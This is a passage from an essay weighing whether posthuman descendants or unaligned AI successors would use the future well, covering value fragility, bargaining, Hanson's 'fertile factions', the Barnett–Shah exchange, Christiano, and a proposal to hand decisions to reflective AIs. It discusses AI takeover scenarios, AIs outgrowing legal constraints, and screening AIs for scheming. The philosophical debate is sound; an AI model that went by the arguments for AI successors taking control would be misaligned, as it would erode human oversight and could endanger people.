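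Many ordinary human wants, such as the desire for food, seem to saturate. But most agents want several things, and most of their resources will go to whichever want saturates last. People may want status or monuments to themselves without limit. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their wealth earns in a year, though this may be between 20 and 50 per cent of what they spend. That is weak evidence about people who own galaxies, but it suggests that getting rich doesn't automatically make people use their surplus for others.

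Carlsmith asks whether, if saturation is what makes humans safe, developers could give AI systems values that saturate too. Nothing about saturation rules this out, and designers may have more control over this feature than parents do. Competition could undo the benefit of saturation among either posthumans or AIs, as in Assadi's example of settlers in space. Saturation therefore gives posthumans at most a small advantage over AI successors.

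An agent might also have all of our values and an extra one, such as making paperclips. The post *On the fragility of values* argues that a world run by such an agent could still be good, and that values are fairly robust once someone has spelled them out completely. It argues that the fragile part is defining them. The argument seems to require some diminishing returns. If human flourishing and paperclips both kept their appeal however much of them existed, the agent would put everything into whichever gave it more value per galaxy. If its interest in paperclips faded after the first few galaxies, it would devote the rest to human flourishing. The difficulty of defining values counts mainly against AI successors, whose builders face the value-loading problem.

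### Dividing the future among many agents

Both fragility and the deeper atheism are about a single agent that controls everything. People have never agreed about values, and Carlsmith notes that we live together partly because nobody has had that much power. A reader of his essay replied that if every powerful newcomer with different values made our situation worse, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us. The reader doubted that anyone would be better off on an Earth with 800 million people instead of 8 billion. This is a good reason to think that living beside agents with other values can be fine, but it doesn't show that they would use the future well if we were gone.

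Dividing resources among agents with different values works better if the agents respect one another's wishes. In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. Most people in a liberal society would think this odd and leave them alone. Niceness here means giving some weight to what others want because they want it. A nice population could have very different values from ours and still let us live as we choose.

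Human descendants have a clearer advantage here than under the other replies. Yudkowsky doesn't expect AI systems to have niceness or empathy by default, whereas posthumans would start with niceness. Posthumans could still lose it, especially under strong competition, and a little niceness may not be enough. Carlsmith says he might wish every ant well but never act on it, because he has too many other priorities.

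Trade can divide resources well even among agents who don't care about one another. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a society in which most people want a pleasant life in the Milky Way, while a small minority wants to fill the universe with as much happiness as possible. If the majority keeps this galaxy and the minority takes the others, both groups get nearly everything they want.

When parties with different values bargain, small differences can be worse than large ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but want people to worship different gods, and Claudia, who mainly cares about the environment. Annie has more to gain from trading with Claudia than with Bob, because she and Bob want to use the same things in incompatible ways. By the same reasoning, posthumans with a slightly different idea of a good life might compete with us for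 every habitable planet, while an AI that wanted only cold rocks in distant galaxies would be easier to satisfy.

However, humans need either something to offer or some protection. Yudkowsky expects AI systems to become so much stronger than people that people would have neither. Matthew Barnett, replying to *Value fragility and AI takeover*, pointed out that the rest of the world is far more powerful than any one selfish person, yet it usually lets that person keep their property. He hopes AI systems would treat us similarly. But the rest of the world consists of people who each benefit from laws that protect individuals, and AI systems might not benefit from laws that protect humans. Future humans could face the same problem with much more powerful posthumans.

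Bargaining also makes threats possible. Someone who doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create a lot of it unless others meet their demands. Suppose 1 per cent of all resources went into carrying out such threats, and the resulting suffering counted 100 times as heavily as an equal amount of happiness. The harm would then cancel out even a perfect use of the other 99 per cent. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats in detail. The danger doesn't obviously depend on whether the bargainers are posthumans or machines.

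### Human futures that fall far short

The fragility of value might matter even if humans stay in control. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live very happy, free lives in and around the solar system, without war or environmental destruction. If value grows in proportion to the number of good lives, this future falls far short of the ideal, though many people would call it close. Even a flourishing Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. A civilisation that filled every galaxy could still lose most of that value by treating conscious software as property, or by having the wrong idea of what makes a life go well.

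They look for moral views that are easier to satisfy and find few. One candidate is the view that good things stop adding value beyond a certain amount, so that a common-sense utopia already has more than half the value of the best result. But if the same limit applies to bad things, and the good and the bad are added up separately, a civilisation spread across 10²² stars would lose more than half of the achievable value if it devoted just one star's worth of resources to bad things.

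MacAskill estimates that the future will achieve about 5 to 10 per cent of its potential on average, provided that humanity avoids disasters such as extinction or takeover by misaligned AI. His earlier estimate was below 1 per cent, and he raised it partly because people with different values might trade. He bases the estimate on arguments about moral theories, with hardly any direct evidence, and it is far more pessimistic than Soares's odds for humans if aliens don't interfere.

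The two estimates measure different things, though. MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles. A future has 10 per cent of the possible value if it is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. A future could score low on this scale and still be "truly wonderful" in absolute terms, so Yudkowsky's claim about nearly worthless futures is much stronger.

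The choice of comparison therefore affects how similar posthumans and AI successors look. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, an average human future is worth 8 and a universe of paperclips is worth 0. The human future and the paperclips both fall far short of the best future, by 92 and 100 points. But the human future might contain billions of happy lives, which would make it better than an empty universe, while the paperclips would be no better than one.

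## Whether shared descent is a reason to accept divergent successors

Suppose posthuman descendants and AI successors end up equally far from present human values, and their futures are equally good or bad by our standards. Many people would still prefer the posthumans because they would be our great-grandchildren, however strange. Robin Hanson thinks this preference is a mistake. In his view, AI systems will be our descendants too, so anyone who can accept strange posthumans should also accept strange machines.

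### Infertile factions

Hanson uses "partiality" for the habit of favouring one side of a difference, such as one's own nation or profession. Lantz paraphrases him as telling Zvi Mowshowitz that everyone needs some partialities, because evolution works only if creatures promote things like themselves. But Hanson thinks some partialities make more sense than others, and in *Fertile Factions* (2023) he proposes testing whether a faction is "fertile", meaning that its members carry more of your genes or memes than other people do. (Memes are pieces of culture, such as beliefs and tastes, that people copy from one another.) Someone who promotes their religion or city helps to spread some of their own genes or memes.

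By this test, favouring your own generation over later ones is infertile, because later generations will also carry your genes and memes. Favouring your own sex is infertile too, since ordinary reproduction needs both sexes. Hanson suspects that people evolved loyalties to many particular fertile factions, then generalised these into a simpler habit of siding with whoever resembles them.

In Quillette, Robin Hanson compares the fear of AI to an imaginary movement against leaving Earth. Its members argue that space is so much bigger than Earth that people who settle there will eventually dominate and might even kill everyone who stayed behind. Hanson replies that space has no settlers yet, and the first would come from Earth, carrying copies of its genes and memes. A ban on leaving would make evolutionary sense only for people who expect their own descendants to do worse than average in space.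 He thinks the same is true of AI. In his view, humans occupy a small part of the space of possible minds, and AI systems that inherit our culture would be descendants who settle the rest.

To see what the argument depends on, suppose that Earth has 10 billion people, 2 per cent of whom share a particular cultural trait with you, and that a trillion new minds could exist elsewhere.

| Share of the new minds with your trait | Total minds with your trait | Share of all minds |
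|---|---|---|
| No new minds exist | 0.2 billion | 2% |
| 2% | 20.2 billion | 2% |
| 1% | 10.2 billion | 1% |
| None | 0.2 billion | 0.02% |

If the new minds carry your trait as often as people on Earth do, you lose nothing by letting them exist. If they carry it half as often, the share of all minds with the trait falls by half, but 51 times as many minds have it, and Hanson also counts the growth of civilisation as a gain. If none of them carry it, you gain nothing, and you could lose everything if they take over Earth.

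A reader of *Fertile Factions* raised this last possibility, pointing out that if artificial minds were completely alien, supporting them would mean the end of our memes. Katja Grace made a similar objection in the conversation that Lantz paraphrased, saying that Hanson was offering a trade in which your descendants get a lot of resources but change so much that you would see no value in them.

Assuming equal divergence does little to support Hanson's argument. If values drift without limit, remote descendants, whether posthuman or AI, will carry few of our present beliefs and tastes. Posthumans might still have some of our DNA, but Hanson thinks most of the inheritance that matters in humans is now cultural. His test therefore gives more support for accepting early AI systems that resemble us than for accepting whatever they turn into.

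### Whether evolution can tell us whom to favour

In Quillette, Hanson calls hostility to strange descendants a "huge evolutionary mistake". An online reply, *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI*, objects that this is an appeal to nature, because people have no duty to want what natural selection favours. Scott Aaronson made much the same objection to Hanson, arguing that only moral reasoning can show which partialities we should have.

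Hanson answered that evolution could supply a moral reason. He had told Mowshowitz that people often find it hard to know what they want. If a theory predicts that they would want to favour their family, and they find that they do, the match gives them some reason to endorse the feeling. No such theory predicts loyalty to one's generation, so that loyalty looks more like an accident and perhaps deserves less weight.

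Hanson's own comparison counts against dismissing loyalty to human beings because of its accidental origin. He says people may have generalised from fertile factions to infertile ones, as they did from fertile sex to infertile sex. But hardly anyone gives up contraception after learning where their sexual desires came from. If an accidental origin doesn't discredit those desires, it doesn't discredit this loyalty either.

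He also argued that creatures loyal to their lineage are more willing to adapt than creatures loyal to their present form, and so will outcompete them. That may well be true, but it is a prediction, and someone can believe it without wanting it to happen.

Evolutionary psychology suggests a reason to treat the two lineages differently. Feelings for children and grandchildren evolved among animals that shared DNA with their offspring. Engineers share no DNA with the AI systems they build, so this explanation of parental love gives no reason to expect love for a constructed mind. Mowshowitz pointed out that AI systems will never have our genes, and Hanson replied that they could have our memes. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* objects that spreading genes and spreading memes are different things, and that a mistake by one standard need not be a mistake by the other. For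 example, a celibate monk who writes a famous book spreads his memes widely without passing on his genes.

Kinship is a weak reason to favour remote posthuman descendants. The share of DNA inherited from an ancestor through a given line halves, on average, with each generation. After 20 generations, or about 500 years, it is 1/2²⁰, or roughly one part in a million, apart from the DNA that all humans have in common. Posthumans who rewrote their genomes might have even less. Adoptive parents also love children who are no more closely related to them than strangers are, so people can feel like parents without sharing genes.

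Mowshowitz had a more practical reason for his partiality. When Hanson complained that people demand much more conformity from AI systems than from their own children, Mowshowitz agreed that he did and thought he was right to. He said he would be "very confused and upset" if his grandchildren differed from him as much as he expects AI systems to. He agreed with Hanson's summary that he was treating humanity as a proxy for other traits he cares about. For instance, he said he liked the idea of humans in space but could see why someone might worry that they would give up music and art, become more powerful than us and return.

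A proxy is useful when people can't directly observe what they care about, and nobody can observe the values of minds that don't exist yet. But Mowshowitz's reason for preferring human descendants depends on their being more likely to keep the traits he wants. If posthumans and AI successors will lose those traits equally, human descent no longer predicts them. So he is rejecting the assumption of equal divergence, and he doesn't offer a reason to prefer posthumans if that assumption is true.

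Aaronson distinguished wanting your group to dominate others from wanting it to survive. He thought many more people, including moral philosophers, would accept the second kind of partiality. It gives people a reason to resist successors who would wipe them out, whether machines or posthumans, even if they don't think that humans are better than AI systems or that their descendants will agree with them.

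### Strange children and grateful descendants

Values don't seem to become acceptable just because our biological descendants hold them. *Problems with Robin Hanson's Quillette Article On AI* imagines that aliens give us a machine that alters eggs and sperm. Children born this way care only about building pyramids to honour the sun god Ra, and would enslave everyone else to build more of them. They would be our descendants in the ordinary sense, but parents would do nothing wrong by refusing to use the machine.

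The essay then changes the example so that the machine gives children exactly their parents' values. It says parents should refuse this too, because the children would lose the freedom to change their minds. Hanson suggests that people horrified by greatly changed descendants may simply dislike change. The essay answers that people can welcome many changes and still reject some. It also agrees that AI systems would be our descendants if they really inherited traits such as love and friendship, but doubts that anyone knows how to build such systems.

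Hanson also appeals to fairness. He told Grace that our ancestors took a risk by letting us exist, since we might have forgotten everything they cared about. When she asked whether we should try to reduce that risk for ourselves, he said this didn't seem feasible or fair, and asked why our descendants shouldn't choose what they become, as we do. He later told Mowshowitz that we are here only because our ancestors did not know how strange things would get and did not coordinate to prevent it.

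Joe Carlsmith replies that this gladness proves little, because almost anyone created with some set of values will be glad to have them. The pyramid-builders would be grateful that their parents used the machine, and a civilisation of paperclip-makers would be glad that humans had not interfered with its development. If a change were justified whenever the people it produced were grateful for it, nearly every change would be justified.

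Part of Hanson's point still holds as an appeal to consistency. A person who resents the idea of medieval bishops controlling modern life has some reason not to control the people of the year 3000. But that person might still be glad if the bishops had prevented a change that both they and we would consider terrible. And if human values drift as far as AI values, that may be a reason to exert more control over both, as Carlsmith argues.

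### Barnett's argument from the next generation

Matthew Barnett reaches a conclusion close to Hanson's by a different route. In *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* (2024), he asks what would be bad about a future that belonged to AI systems that don't share human preferences. He considers three moral views:

- Total utilitarians want the universe to contain as much well-being as possible, and don't mind who has it.
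- Species preservationists want humanity to survive for its own sake.
- Near-termists care mainly about people who are alive now or soon will be.

Barnett argues that utilitarians have only weak reasons to prefer a human future. He thinks sophisticated AI systems will probably be conscious, and that training on human data will give them many human moral concepts. He also points out that few people are utilitarians, so human control would not mean utilitarian control. He rejects species preservationism because it favours beings based on their species. He thinks human extinction would be bad mainly because everyone alive at the time would die, and he doesn't consider this far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades.

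In the comments, Rohin Shah, who works on AI alignment, found it "pretty wild" to expect AI systems with unknown values to serve utilitarian goals better than humans, some of whom are known to be utilitarians. He offered a simple model. Suppose a million different values are compatible with humanity's moral concepts, and humans hold 1,000 of them, including Shah's own. A future that weighted all human values equally would give Shah's a weight of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose an AI population holds 1,000 values picked at random from the million. There is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that Shah's are among them, so their expected weight is

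1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

From Shah's point of view, the human future is a thousand times better. The same would be true for anyone else with current human values.

Barnett asked whether Shah would say the same about ordinary generational replacement. We know some of the values of people alive today, but not those of the people who will replace them. If unknown values count against AI systems, they seem to count against our grandchildren too. Barnett expected the reply that the next generation will still be human. He thought this assumed that moral values are innate, which he considered a bold claim with little evidence. He also expected the reply that we have seen many human generations and know roughly how they change. He answered that utilitarianism hardly existed as a cultural movement 500 or 1,000 years ago, so it may be quite fragile among humans as well.

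He concluded that anyone seriously worried about drift between generations should move towards the near-termist view. On that view, humans are special because of the lives and preferences of people who exist now, and belonging to the species matters little.

Shah accepted part of this, saying it would be very bad if future people believed that "the only glory is in war" and had the power to act on it. But he expected his values to correlate more with those of future humans than with those of unaligned AI systems, because he shares more background with the humans. His argument doesn't require values to be innate, since some values might be useful in many human cultures but not in AI cultures.

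Extending Shah's model shows how long such an advantage might last. Suppose each human generation keeps 90 per cent of the previous generation's values, chosen at random, and replaces the rest with random picks from the million. After one generation, the expected weight of Shah's values is still about 900 times what it would be in the random AI population. After 66 generations, or about 1,650 years, it is only about twice as much. So Shah can be right about our grandchildren even if Barnett is right about people in the distant future. However, an AI population trained on human writing would not start from a random set, so its initial disadvantage could be much smaller than a factor of a thousand.

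Shah also doubted that worry about value drift is a reason to focus on present people. He would rather spread his values, and he expected many future people to agree with him more than many living people do. Barnett replied that he was discussing how to preserve the present generation's values, not Shah's own. That makes Barnett's conclusion less useful to people who care about particular values, such as kindness, and don't mind which generation holds them.

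Barnett then listed other changes that would bring in minds less like ours, such as genetic engineering, uploading people onto computers and the arrival of conscious aliens through a portal. Shah thought the first two were broadly fine because he still expected the resulting values to be close to his own. He was more worried about human-level aliens than about unaligned AI of the same ability, since we would have less control over the aliens. Shah made these judgements quickly, but he seems to have based them on likely values and control, and to have treated shared ancestry only as evidence about those.

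Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, thought Barnett should have compared the humans and AI systems that reflect on morality and try to do good. Many humans and many AI systems might be selfish or never think carefully about morality, but Greenblatt argued that this affects both sides about equally. He expected thoughtful humans to converge substantially towards views like his, but AI systems to agree with him less, because current training might give them messy and oddly specific values. Even if humans and AI systems both tried to create good experiences, he thought one group could easily consider the other's efforts a hundredth as valuable as its own.

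Greenblatt's answer depends on convergence through reflection, which William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse doubt even among humans. Greenblatt expects human preferences to change radically over millions of years, so he can't rely on people keeping their present values and instead needs their reflection to stay on a path he would endorse. It would not stay on such a path if human descendants diverged as much as AI successors.

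We also have reason to care about present people whether or not anyone's values survive. Children normally replace their parents without killing them, while a violent AI takeover could kill billions of people who want to live. Hanson warns that posthumans could do the same, but the harm would come from the violence, not the difference in values. Barnett takes such deaths seriously but also counts what present people would lose if AI came later. He cites models by the economist Chad Jones in which, under some assumptions about how much people value extra income, the benefits of AI could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. Under other assumptions, the acceptable risk is far lower unless AI also greatly reduces deaths from other causes.

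### Successors that are not descendants

In his 2018 post *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks which minds we could be happy to hand the future to, even if they did not share our preferences. He rejects the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. Christiano says people get this idea by comparing AI systems to children. He thinks it would be just as accurate to compare them to companies, and to imagine an automated PepsiCo spreading through the universe in pursuit of its own strange version of profit.

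Barnett replies that an automated PepsiCo might be conscious and enjoy its success. He doesn't think a person's wish for a luxury watch is much worthier than an AI system's wish for a paperclip. Christiano puts more weight on what a successor wants. If we wouldn't be happy for it to get what it wants, he doubts that much of value would appear as a side effect, because nobody would be trying to produce it. A being can also deserve moral consideration without being a suitable heir, so someone might think it wrong to torture a conscious PepsiCo and still not want to give it the galaxy.

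Christiano looks for a better candidate by imagining a simulation of Earth that runs until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less mature than ours. We would then show its members the real world and let them take over. They would have their own evolutionary history, so they would be neither our descendants nor AI systems trained on our culture. We could first test whether they were "nice", meaning roughly that they would hand control to a similar civilisation in our position. Christiano finds the golden rule very compelling, and on this view a civilisation's willingness to treat others as we treat it would matter more than its ancestry.

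A civilisation that would give control to anyone would be a poor choice of successor, because its own successor might be terrible. We would need one that checks whether its candidates are nice and whether they would check their own candidates in the same way. Readers of the post argued about whether we could predict such behaviour without simulating a civilisation running its own simulations. According to *Thinking About Morally Valuable Unaligned AI*, which summarises the post, Christiano still thinks it would be better to build an aligned AI, which would let people keep their options open and think longer before giving up control.

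Others would make the transfer on purpose once AI systems are good enough. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues that humans should eventually let AI systems make most important decisions. The blogger would choose systems that change their values in response to good moral arguments. The blogger also says that before handing over power, people should have strong evidence that the systems aren't scheming, are good at philosophy, and don't want to lock in their present values. The systems should also have proved themselves on less important decisions, such as running a company.

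Bentham's Bulldog uses value drift to support this plan. Over long periods, human values will either stay roughly the same or change a great deal. Keeping them the same would require locking them in, which would be like the ancient Egyptians imposing their values on every later society. If they will change anyway, people can't object to reflective AI on the grounds that its values may become alien to us. Change guided by careful thought would be better than change toward whatever spreads most efficiently. The post compares the plan to leaving the world to future generations, which most people support even though they expect to disagree with some of their descendants' views.

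This is a better argument than descent for accepting divergence, because it gives a reason to expect some changes to be improvements. It would apply equally well to posthumans who reflected carefully. Bentham's Bulldog favours AI because people could design it to be far more virtuous than evolution made us. Yudkowsky and Soares fear that training will instead leave out the kindness evolution happened to produce. The plan also assumes that people can recognise good moral reasoning when they dislike its conclusion, and if they can't, they may not be able to tell whether an AI is wise or only persuasive.

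For people who care more about their own values than about moral truth, Bentham's Bulldog suggests a division like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. Humans could keep the solar system and a large share of other resources, while reflective AI systems decided what to do with distant galaxies. The AI systems would have to keep to the agreement after they became much stronger than humans.

### Law or shared values

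Hanson thinks agreements of this kind matter more than what successors want. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he asks readers to imagine having to leave their country and choose another. He doubts that they would choose by how its people answered the World Values Survey. They would want to live near people they like, buy good things cheaply and be safe from robbery and murder. Retirees would care less about whether anyone needed their skills, but just as much about safety.

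He expects humans to be in the position of those retired people once robots become vastly more capable. We would have little to sell, but our savings could buy a comfortable life in a very strange world if robots respected our property. He thinks we would be safest if the robots dealt with each other under the same law they used with us, presumably because they would then have their own reasons to preserve it.

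Hanson developed the idea in *Seek Peace, Not Values* (2010), a reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that powerful AI with the wrong values would lead to disaster. Hanson answered that people already keep the peace with foreigners through trade, contracts and treaties. They need to know what behaviour to expect from one another, but they don't need to want the same things. He recommended that humans and robots live among one another and form mixed alliances. He acknowledged that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their keep. But horses owned nothing, and he thought people with modest savings and secure property rights could do much better.

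If Hanson is right, we should prefer a machine that obeys the law to a great-grandchild who doesn't. But his argument mainly addresses the fear of violence rather than the fear that the future will be nearly worthless.

Successors who care about us would also be much better than successors who merely trade with us. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, an online reply to Hanson, distinguishes two senses of "shared values". Two people who each want good food for themselves share a value in one sense, but neither cares whether the other eats well. People who hope for AI with the right values want it to care about their good as well as its own. The post compares the gains from trading with the world economy to the gains from having a world economy whose greatest wish was to please you.

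Aaronson disagreed with Hanson about safety too. In Lantz's paraphrase, Aaronson said that if powerful agents have values fundamentally alien to yours, you will worry that no law can protect you. He gave the example of a Jewish person deciding whether to move back to Europe in the 1930s. A country's laws might have looked acceptable, but the person would also have wanted to know about its culture, because law and culture change together.

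Hanson replied that competition and law constrain large companies even though companies don't share our values. Aaronson said that companies consist of people, so someone is responsible when a company does something terrible. Hanson thought this accountability came from the law, not human nature, and that an AI system in the same job would have to behave if the law could hold it accountable. Aaronson asked how the law would do that, since many jobs exist mostly to provide someone to blame. Hanson said we know many ways but haven't chosen one, and Aaronson remained sceptical.

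A fine deters only an agent that wants to keep its money, and the threat of shutdown works only if someone is strong enough to carry it out. A reader of *Prefer Law to Values* argued that the law would therefore need effective ways to prevent concentrations of power. If posthuman descendants and AI successors diverge equally from human values, Aaronson's warning about powerful agents with alien values also applies to our own great-grandchildren.
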